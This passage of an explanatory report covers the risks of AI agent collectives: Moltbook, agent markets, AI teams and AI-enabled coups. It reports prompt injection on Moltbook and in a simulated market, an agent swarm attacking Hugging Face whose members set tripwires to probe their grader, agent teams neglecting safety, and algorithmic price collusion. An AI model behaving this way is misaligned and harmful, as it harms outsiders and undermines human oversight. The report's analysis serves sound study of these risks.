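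Auditors also need a measure they can compare across companies. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. The company hopes a shared measure could become a basis for agreements on the pace of development.

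OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to publish these figures, but perplexity would be a poor measure on its own. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only the first stage of training and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they process text differently. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many agents a laboratory runs or what they can access.

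### Limiting the number of agents

A more drastic response would be to outlaw large swarms of agents. It is easier to count agents than to judge intentions, and a limit would stop a laboratory from starting far more agents than it can supervise. The Hugging Face attack would have been smaller with 20 agents than with 700.

But a fixed limit would also stop large groups from doing harmless work, such as testing software, and a company could divide one swarm into several that each stay below the limit. A limit would not have prevented the September incident, which involved a single model. Danger also depends on more than the number of agents, since 10,000 agents that can only read public papers are less dangerous than ten with access to a power grid.

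A limit based on how many agents people can supervise would be more practical. If an agent makes one decision an hour that needs human approval and each review takes two minutes, one reviewer can handle 30 agents. A laboratory could run more agents by hiring reviewers or reducing the number of decisions that need approval, for instance by cutting off the agents' access to outside systems. The rule would have to define which decisions need approval, because a company could otherwise meet it by classifying nearly everything as routine. It should also include a measure of how carefully people review, or reviewers could satisfy it by approving changes without comment, as many did at the company He and colleagues studied.

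## Open networks of agents and their human owners

Unlike a laboratory, which controls every agent it runs, an open network admits agents from anyone who signs up. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and more than a dozen studies have since examined it. Agents post, comment and vote there much as people do on Reddit, while their owners watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program that can work on the owner's device, according to the broadcaster DW. The owner writes the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens the agents to programmable personas.

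Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Later research found that people were responsible for much of this activity, which many commentators had taken as a sign that machines were starting to organise themselves.

### How many agents and how many people

The size of the network depends heavily on what one counts. The security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database and compared the number of agents with the number of owners (*Hacking Moltbook*). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted the agents that were active in public (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026). The Brazilian magazine Exame recorded the site's own totals on 1 October (*Quem decide o que a IA publica?*, 2026).

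| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, about 31 January | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Their human owners | 17,000 | Wiz |
| Active agents | 185,000 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Registered agents, 1 October | 2.92 million | Exame |
| Registered agents linked to a person, 1 October | 214,000 | Exame |

The first two rows give 88 agents per owner, but most of those agents may never have posted. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short script. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of shared control, such as identical posts, and found at least one such sign in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. In the largest case, agents under 136 names posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times. Nobody has a reliable count of the people behind the active agents.

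### How much of the activity came from people

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to try to distinguish agents acting on their own from those influenced by people. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, often every four hours, to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt it at any moment. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.30. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

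Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of six viral themes, including the religion, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough because the timing measure can misclassify agents. An agent with twelve gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 48 hours, because its owner's computer was off for a weekend, scores 1.59 and would count as human-influenced. An agent whose owner schedules advertising every four hours would count as autonomous. Li found no link between an agent's timing and either the content of its posts or the profile of its owner. The main supporting evidence is from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared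 with 36.9% overall, but this may only reflect how attentive their owners were.

Separate evidence supports the finding about viral posts. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed on the site. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) acknowledges that, for ordinary traffic, outsiders cannot tell whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or actually a person.

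### The open database and the sale to Meta

The shutdown followed a security failure. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all the code. On 31 January Wiz reported to the site that a configuration mistake had left its entire database open. Outsiders could read 35,000 email addresses, agents' private messages and the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents. They could also post as any agent and alter any post, so the votes and reputation scores from those days are unreliable too. The team fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted the site.

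Attackers could influence agents through an ordinary post, without access to the database. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text, hoping that a language model will follow them as if they came from its owner. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found such instructions in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. If an agent that reads the site also has access to its owner's email, an injection could cause damage well beyond the network.

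Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who valued Moltbook's "registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". According to Moltbook's own figures from October, the registry had linked only 7.3% of agents to a person.

The site was still running then, but a few accounts dominated it. Exame found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts it sampled from June to September, up from 6% in the viral phase. It also found that discussion had shifted from consciousness to engineering and security. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48. Exame could not establish whether the account had an exemption or the site had stopped enforcing the limit.

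### Why accounts are a poor count of minds

A standard measure of concentration converts the accounts' shares of the posts into an equivalent number of equally active accounts. It is 1 divided by the sum of s², where s is each account's share. The busiest account in Exame's sample wrote 10.2% of the posts, and the other nine wrote about 42% between them. The result therefore cannot exceed 33, however the remaining posts are divided among other accounts, while the site has 2.92 million registered agents.

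Even those 33 may not be independent. If one owner's 88 agents all ran on the same model, and their errors had the 0.68 correlation found earlier for copies of one model, they would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent contributors.

The agents also hardly responded to each other. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms, and that most comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. De Marzo and colleagues found patterns familiar from human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. But such patterns can arise without much conversation, so they are weak evidence of a society of agents.

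### General intelligence from a patchwork

Moltbook had many agents but little division of labour. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers what would happen if agents did divide up their work. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test before release. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is that it may instead first appear in a network of narrower agents, none of which is general on its own.

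The argument starts from the uneven skills of current models, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. A network can cover these gaps by sending each task to whichever agent does it best. To produce a financial report, one agent could search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth combine the results. Cost is another reason to use a network, because a cheap specialist often makes more sense than the most expensive general model. Shared communication standards already let agents from different companies find and hire each other. If connecting them becomes nearly free, the network could grow quickly, and a better program for assigning tasks could make it suddenly more capable. No developer would be responsible for testing the resulting system, and perhaps nobody would notice the change.

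The premise about single models has weakened since the paper was published. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The paper cites a horizon below three hours for most models, but by May 2026 METR put one model's at 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving this fast, one may become general before any network does. The economic argument would still favour networks, since a general model can also delegate work to cheaper ones. But coordination has drawbacks too, and the poor results of AI panels on shared questions show that adding agents does not reliably add ability. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to monitor networks, though there is no evidence yet that one is close to general intelligence.

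### The proposed market and one transaction in it

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether they were designed or arose on their own, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. By default, they will arise unplanned and their effects will spread easily. Tomašev and colleagues want designed markets that limit this spread, with agents reaching outside data and services only through approved gateways. Safety tests for each agent, constant monitoring and outside regulation would add further protection.

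Suppose a hospital wants to check a year of supplier invoices and recover any overcharges. A small firm offers an agent for the job. To register the agent on a market, the firm proves its legal identity, and the market's directory links that identity to a cryptographic key used to sign everything the agent does. After the agent passes its safety tests and the firm shows proof of insurance, the agent gets the role of "data analyst", which gives it access only to invoice tools.

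The hospital's agent compares track records and offers $400. A smart contract, a program that moves money under set conditions, holds the fee and a $2,000 bond from the firm. The analyst agent hires another registered agent to read scanned invoices. The market records every request and result in a log that nobody can edit. When the report arrives, an AI judge compares it with the contract and releases the fee, but the bond stays locked for another month. A hospital employee must approve the refund claims before they leave the market.

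One supplier then proves that it charged correctly. Investigators use the log to trace the error to a misread decimal point and a check that the analyst agent skipped. An independent AI overseer rules that the firm was negligent. The firm forfeits the bond to the injured party or an insurance pool, and its agent loses reputation. If the breach were serious, the market could suspend the agent at once. If similar false claims multiplied, a circuit breaker would raise the cost of transactions, slow particular agents or halt the market until someone found the cause.

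The layers work well together only if they fail independently, as the paper acknowledges. If four layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, one in 10,000 gets past all four when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same actions. An AI judge and an AI overseer built on the same model as the agents they check would be closer to the second case.

### Who would run the market

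Someone has to keep the directory, appoint the judges and decide when to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who gained control of this system could disable it or use it as a weapon, and they want several independent bodies to oversee it. They don't say who would appoint these bodies. A company that owned the market and earned a fee on each trade would lose that fee whenever it stopped a trade. Moltbook's hyperactive accounts suggest that a commercial owner may apply its own limits loosely.

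Agents could learn to stay just below a published threshold, so the paper recommends keeping the conditions that trigger a halt secret. But a firm that loses a day's business to a halt cannot easily contest it without knowing the rule, and outsiders cannot check whether the operator exempted its own agents.

### Whether users would stay

Safety checks cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that careless agents would undercut careful ones. Suppose a checked agent charges $100 and fails 2% of the time, while an unchecked one charges $70 and fails 10% of the time. If a failure costs the buyer $200, the buyer's expected cost is $104 with the checked agent and $90 with the unchecked one, so the buyer chooses the unchecked agent. If each failure also costs someone outside the trade $500, the expected cost to everyone is $114 with the checked agent and $140 with the unchecked one, so the buyer's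 choice is worse for society.

The price alone therefore does not protect outsiders. The paper proposes taxes on harmful side effects, and a tax equal to the outsider's expected loss would make the checked agent cheaper here ($114 against $140). But the buyer can avoid the tax by using an unregulated market, where the unchecked agent still costs only $90 in total. Setting the tax also requires estimating the harm in advance, which the paper concedes may be beyond current abilities. Users would probably stay in the regulated market only if they needed it for something valuable, such as access to banks or insurance, or if the law required agents to identify themselves everywhere.

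### Whether reputation can be bought or abandoned

Reputation deters cheating only if cheaters cannot start again under a new name. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a reputation system for agents that share a knowledge base, in which newcomers have very little influence. But if a new identity has a hundredth of the influence of an established one, 1,000 new identities together have as much influence as ten established agents. The paper acknowledges that creating identities costs almost nothing and that a waiting period hardly hinders a patient attacker. It recommends charging operators for registration and limiting how fast they can create agents.

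Tying each agent to a legal owner would help more, although owners can set up new companies. They could also sell a well-regarded agent together with its key, and the buyer could use its reputation to commit one large fraud. While Moltbook's database was open, an intruder could take over the most admired accounts without buying them.

Bonds make it costly to abandon an identity, but only if the overseer catches enough cheats. Suppose cheating brings in $1,000 and the overseer detects one case in five. A $2,000 bond then costs a cheat $400 on average, so cheating is still profitable. The bond would have to exceed $5,000 to remove the profit, and many small honest firms could not afford to lock up that much.

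### What experiments with agent markets found

Two experiments have tested how agents trade, though neither tested bonds or circuit breakers. In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents in a simulated market. The models strongly favoured the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. When sellers used prompt injection, some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulators, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. These models are now old, so their exact results matter less than how widely they differed.

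In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs that mixed a stronger and a weaker model, people with the stronger one got better deals, but those with the weaker one did not notice. This is a problem for any reputation system that relies on customer ratings, because customers who do not know they got a poor deal will not report it. An auditor who reads only the agents' messages would also miss some problems. In earlier research cited by Tomašev and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without exchanging a message.

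### Harm assembled from harmless parts

An open market would let a rural clinic hire a translator, a statistician and an expert in drug regulation for an afternoon. Someone with a harmful aim could use the same market to divide a project into ordinary-looking tasks, so that no contributor sees the whole. Each agent could follow all its safety rules and still contribute to the harm. People could also contribute unwittingly, since Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to hire human experts for narrow or physical tasks.

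The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 divided its work into innocent-looking tasks, but it gave them to one company's model, and that company could eventually see the pattern. In an open network, the tasks could go to dozens of suppliers that share no records. There is no publicly known case of someone causing serious harm by splitting the work this way across a market of independent agents.

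Better safety training for each agent would do little about this, because the danger comes from the combination. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests monitoring whole populations of agents, including mapping which agents influence which others. In the proposed market, an overseer could also use the log and the owners' verified identities to link tasks that one customer had spread among many suppliers. A customer with several false identities could hide those links, so this safeguard depends on the quality of the identity checks.

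Honest customers also divide their work, often to protect a trade secret or a patient's privacy. An overseer who can reassemble every project would learn these secrets, giving a hostile government or a rival company good reason to break in. Limiting reassembly to a few dangerous fields and recording each search would expose less, but it would miss dangerous projects in fields nobody thought to list.

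## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases differ most in how much of the work people still do and in what the collective can do on its own.

| Case | Work done by people | How contributions combine | Power to act | Who controls it | Main benefit | Main harm | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | All rating, about half of displayed notes | Bridging algorithm | Adds notes to posts | X | Fast corrections | Biased or missing corrections | Attempts to remove notes documented, operator bias forecast |
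| AI-mediated deliberation | Opinions, criticism and final ranking | Schulze voting method | None, only advises | The organiser | Common ground among many people | A sponsor steers the result | Forecast |
| Forecasting and markets | Anything from none to all | Median or market price | None in tournaments, payouts in markets | The site or exchange | Early warning | Leaked secrets, rigged outcomes | Partly documented, without AI |
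| Influence campaigns | Strategy, and sharing by unwitting users | Apparent popularity | Posts and private messages | A hidden operator | Cheap persuasion for good causes | Synthetic consensus | Campaigns documented, persuasion demonstrated in tests, large effects forecast |
| Software flaws | Most checking and repair | A test of each finding | Repairs or break-ins | Nobody overall | Safer software | Break-ins | Documented |
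| AI laboratories | Goals and supervision | Management and automated review | Broad access to computer systems | The company | Faster research | Agents attack outsiders | Documented |
| Open agent networks | Unclear, often substantial | Votes, or prices in planned markets | Whatever access owners grant | The platform and thousands of owners | Specialists divide up work | Harmful projects split into harmless tasks | Forecast |

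The best-documented harms come from collectives that act directly on computers. This may be partly because break-ins are easier to notice. A company can find traces of an intruder on its servers, but a town may never learn that a sponsor steered its consultation.

### How consistent members form an inconsistent group

Suppose three engineers have to decide whether to shut down a server. They agree to shut it down if and only if a rogue agent has taken it over and a backup is ready.

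| | Has an agent taken it over? | Is a backup ready? | Shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the shutdown that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in *Group Agency* (2011). It can arise even when everyone reasons well and acts in good faith.

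Larger groups can produce the same inconsistency. If each engineer answered the first two questions by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%, would produce it. In a very large group, the figure approaches 25%. Both conditions would win a majority about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the members would accept both themselves, so the shutdown would nearly always lose. Real opinions are not random in this way, and the true rate depends on how they are distributed.

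In an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, List also gives an example where pooling answers works well. In the 1990s, the political scientist Nicholas Miller took students' answers to multiple-choice exams and invented an extra student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better than the average real one. Exam questions can usually be marked separately, whereas the engineers' three questions are logically connected.

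List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can simultaneously accept every combination of consistent views, treat all members alike and all questions alike, and always give complete and consistent answers. The engineers could vote only on the two conditions and let those results determine the decision. Their group would then be consistent, but it would shut down the server against the wishes of two of its three members.

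A group can therefore hold a position that most of its members reject. List argues that some groups are agents in their own right, provided they represent their surroundings in some way, have goals and can act to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd walking through a public square does not. Moltbook in its first days was closer to the crowd. The researcher David Holtz, quoted in Ramos's *Emergent Behavior*, found that 93.5% of comments there received no reply.

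### Safe agents in unsafe teams

Teams of AI agents can also behave worse than their members for reasons that have little to do with logic. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting proposals and two software tasks, including one for sorting patients with suspected sepsis. The teams were less safe than the single agents, even though the models had gone through alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend.

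Much of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's job. More capable models did not reliably do better. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

Asking the agents to criticise each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help. Appointing one agent to take charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish a document with the safety requirements. An organisation can make either change without retraining a model, which is encouraging, but the study covered only twelve tasks.

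UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* describes a related experiment by Anthropic and the MATS Program. The teams met business goals much better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical on average. In an intensive-care scenario, single agents mostly tried to miss fewer cases of sepsis. Teams found most of the solutions with the lowest cost per patient, and those solutions missed more cases. This study also used twelve tasks, at least one of them similar to Jones's, so the two results are probably not independent evidence.

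### How competition can punish restraint

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that well-behaved agents may lose out to less careful ones. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch. Fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect agents to face the same choice with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to support the careful ones.

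Even a small advantage can matter if it persists. Suppose careful agents earn 95 for every 100 that careless ones earn, and each group's share of the business grows in proportion to its earnings. If the careful group starts with nine times as much business, this ratio falls by 5% each round, and the two groups are level after about 43 rounds. That takes more than four decades if a round is a yearly fishing season, but only about six weeks if the agents trade daily.

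The argument assumes that restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage and that customers do not reward it. If careless agents cheat their own customers, careful ones may gain business. But competition offers little protection to outsiders such as the whales, who are not customers. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that post misleading material, which benefits the agent posting it but harms everyone.

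Too little competition can also be harmful. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes market experiments in which language models divided up products or otherwise competed less, without being told to. This would harm customers, even though each agent was successfully pursuing its assigned goal. Bariach and Law accept that safer agents make the overall environment safer, but they want as much investment in the rules and incentives that agents share as in the training of each model.

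### When a project no longer needs willing people

A large project used to need many people, who could refuse, leak or strike. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed. As ScienceBlog points out, Russia's Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of people for its 2016 influence operation. One former employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, had already leaked details of its work to journalists in 2015.

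Projects with more participants are much harder to keep secret. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing the project, a project with 20 people has an 82% chance of staying secret, while one with 500 people has a 0.7% chance.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into a model that an army later adopts. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

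This is a forecast, and it depends on systems much more capable and reliable than today's. Soldiers, engineers and power-station staff can still refuse to cooperate. The argument applies sooner to work done entirely on computers, such as propaganda and surveillance, than to controlling a city's streets.

Human refusal is also a weak check in some of the cases where it matters most. In July 1942, the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, offered to excuse any who did not feel able to take part in shooting Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men*, only about a dozen accepted at first, and the massacre went ahead. People under the same orders and social pressure do not decide independently, so the secrecy calculation overstates the protection of a large group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument still holds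 if refusal stops only some projects, because replacing people would remove even that partial check.

AI could also help the people who watch for abuses of power. A newspaper, court or opposition party could use it to search millions of records for illegal orders, a job that once needed a large staff. But they need access to the records and to good enough models. A government that controls both could gain far more from AI than its critics.

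Another possible check is for AI systems to refuse to take part. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents declined to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*. Their refusals did not stop the attack. Of the 533 agents active when the group found a method of attack, more than 90% joined in, UA.News reports. In the experiment by Anthropic and MATS, some agents refused on ethical grounds to help prepare a proposal, but the others could stop messaging them and carry on without them.

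A team can also bypass a person who refuses, but that person can go to the police or a journalist. The threat of being sacked may also restrain an employee but may not deter an agent. War on the Rocks describes agents in the Hugging Face incident that set hidden tripwires to learn about their grader, although this could end their own runs. It warns against attributing this behaviour to loyalty or fear of death.

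Copies of one model are likely to refuse or comply together. If the model reliably refuses to help with a coup, a leader cannot find a more willing copy, which would make AI a stronger check than human conscience. But anyone who can retrain the model could remove the refusal from every copy at once, so the protection depends on who controls training and whether others can inspect it.

### Losing influence without a coup

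*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it from them. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour, thought and participation. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition encourages each company or government to keep replacing people, and losing influence in one area weakens people's influence in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

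No single step has to be a mistake. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* makes the same point about handing tasks to agents. Anthropic expects some institutions to combine people and agents, and others to use only agents where agents are faster or cheaper.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) gives a more concrete example. Suppose a government verifies the identity of everyone who comments on a proposed law, so that no comment is fake. Officials have usually taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about the issue. Once AI writes most of the letters, officials can no longer judge this from the text, and they may misread what the public wants. Better-behaved models would not help, because every letter is already genuine and harmless.

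Losing economic leverage may not mean losing political power. Most pensioners no longer work, but they have considerable influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. Norway has remained democratic even though its large oil revenues make its government less dependent on taxing wages. But both examples rely on institutions that people built while their labour was still essential. Those institutions have lasted so far, but they might not survive if nearly everyone lost that leverage. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also acknowledge that new kinds of democratic institution could become possible if thinking and coordination take less effort.

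The seven cases provide only early signs of such a loss, such as the drop in human code review at the software company that doubled its output. But when people do less of the work, it does not follow that they are unable to take it back. OpenAI paused training twice, and curl's maintainers stopped accepting security reports for a month. Stronger evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be an organisation that tried to restore human control and failed because it could no longer function without its agents.

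### Control of the question and the rule

In the server example, whoever chooses the voting procedure decides the outcome. Suppose there are 999 engineers, with 333 holding each of the three views. A direct vote rejects the shutdown by 666 to 333, so its supporters would need 334 more votes to win. If the organiser instead holds a separate vote on each condition, both pass by 666 to 333, and the shutdown goes ahead with no new supporters.

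In most of the cases, power comes from controlling the information that a collective uses. Removing one statement changed the winner in the bus lane example, and an edit to a map could settle bets on the war in Ukraine. X decides which posts enter the feeds for AI writers. An intruder in Moltbook's open database could have posted as any agent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a government that buys an AI model also adopts its developer's rules about what is acceptable, which moves some authority away from elected officials.

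The number of members still matters when the rules are fixed and someone can easily add more. A few coordinated raters can block a community note, and two invented residents could change the result of the bus lane vote. Control of the infrastructure matters less when nobody owns the whole collective, as in the search for software flaws. Someone assessing a collective therefore has to ask who can change its rules as well as who can join it.

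### Judgements fail more slowly than actions

When a collective only produces judgements, any harm usually comes from someone else acting on them. A city council can reject a biased group statement, and a minister can ask for a second forecast. The delay before they act gives people time to find a mistake, and the organiser can often correct the result afterwards.

Agents with access to tools leave much less time to respond. If 700 agents each make 45 decisions an hour, the rate at Anthropic in August, and a supervisor takes a day to respond, the agents will have made 756,000 decisions by then. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI recognised its agents' part in it. A victim can repair its servers after such an attack, but it cannot make stolen data secret again.

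The boundary between producing information and acting depends more on what a collective is connected to than on its members. A forecasting bot starts to act when its owner gives it a trading account, although its forecasts stay the same. Influence campaigns fall in between because they produce only messages, but those messages can lead people to harass someone or stay away from the polls.

Some judgements are also hard to reverse. A false report just before an election may do its damage before anyone can correct it, and nobody can make a published software flaw secret again. A biased consultation may go unnoticed for years. Slow failure is an advantage only if someone checks the results in time to change course.

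### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to compare such risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, then revise their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. For most questions, they rated only risks they knew well.

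Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order means little. Experts gave power centralisation an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8%. Their estimate fell to 11% with practical, cost-effective safeguards. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

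These figures cover more than the chance of a coup, because the study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to rights or democracy. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and that worried experts may have been more likely to take part.

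Multi-agent risks, which include conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems, were not among the five most severe risks or the five most common concerns in the survey. A lack of specialists does not explain this, since 109 participants claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 80 in power centralisation. But the survey ended before Moltbook opened and before the attack on Hugging Face. The categories also overlap, so an expert worried about agents working together to hack systems could have classed that as a cyberattack risk.

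Participants disagreed about how multi-agent failures would unfold. One feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off to find a fault. Another expected many narrow agents to cause many smaller harms, and thought this made an all-or-nothing catastrophe less likely. They also disagreed about whether the companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not settle this, because the answer depends on how far back along a chain of causes responsibility should reach.

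## Levers that shift the balance between benefit and harm

Levers work best where someone already controls the collective, as with X, which could change how it ranks notes tomorrow. Nobody has that kind of control over how the whole world searches for software flaws. Whoever does control a collective can also misuse the levers. Several levers fail unless someone can tell how many separate people or companies are behind a set of accounts.

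### Who may take part

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose giving people a digital proof that they are human, without revealing who they are. One common design has four steps:

1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that an AI system cannot produce, such as a passport. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
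2. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without learning it.
3. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to compute a tag. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag comes from a validly signed secret but reveals nothing else about the secret.
4. The site checks whether it has seen the tag before. The same person always produces the same tag there, so nobody can open a second account or return after a ban. On other sites the person's tags look unrelated, so the sites cannot link them, even with the issuer's help.

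Credentials also have to expire or require renewal, which limits theft and sale. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can speak online. Having several issuers slightly raises the number of accounts each person can hold. If a site accepts four issuers and allows two accounts per credential, one person can hold eight accounts, which is still far fewer than a thousand.

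The European Union may soon offer a basis for such a system. Its member states must provide residents with a free digital identity wallet, and each person's identity data must be unique within the country. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes that people show this data once to an issuer, which signs a batch of tokens without seeing them, much as someone could sign a page inside a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The browser would then spend one token at each site, which would learn only that a person vouches for the visitor. But the wallets do not yet restrict people to one pseudonym per issuer, so someone could collect more tokens than the design intends.

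World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already issues proofs of personhood based on iris scans. The company says more than 18 million people hold one, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a site that accepted only these proofs would exclude almost everyone. Many more people have government documents, but Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million have no official identification.

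Even a private proof requires people to trust whoever enrols them. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design for repeat checks in which a sealed-off program on a cloud server processes raw facial data, although World also has a method that keeps the comparison on the user's phone. Governments can withhold credentials from dissidents, and readers may dismiss anyone who posts without one. Sites can still track visitors through their browsers and network addresses, which the credential does not hide.

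Adler and colleagues illustrate the benefits with invented platforms, so there is little evidence of how much personhood credentials would reduce manipulation in practice. The clearest warning comes from Idena, a system that tested whether its members were human. Porcelli notes that members rented their keys to "puppeteers". Strict limits on accounts do not prevent renting, but they make it more expensive because an operator needs a new person for nearly every persona.

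Agent identifiers address a different problem, because a useful agent has no reason to pose as a person. An operator registers a cryptographic key that its agents use to sign each request, so a site can slow down or ban all of that operator's agents together. Porcelli describes two existing building blocks. Web Bot Auth lets programs sign their requests, and authenticated delegation extends common login standards to record who sent an agent and what it may do. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* reports that World has begun to offer a related service, which lets banks identify agents through proofs from the users who delegate tasks to those agents.

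An identifier can show only that a real person is behind an agent, or it can name that person. Leaving out the name protects privacy, but Adler and colleagues concede that a victim cannot sue someone who remains anonymous. Including it makes a lawsuit possible but creates a list that a hostile government could seize. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the names and release one only on a court's order.

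Voluntary identifiers might be enough if honest operators adopted them and lacking one came to look suspicious, as Adler and colleagues suggest. The argument is weaker where honest people have good reasons to stay anonymous, as a group that uses agents to archive censored posts might. Moltbook had linked few of its agents to a person, so wide adoption is far from certain.

### How contributions combine

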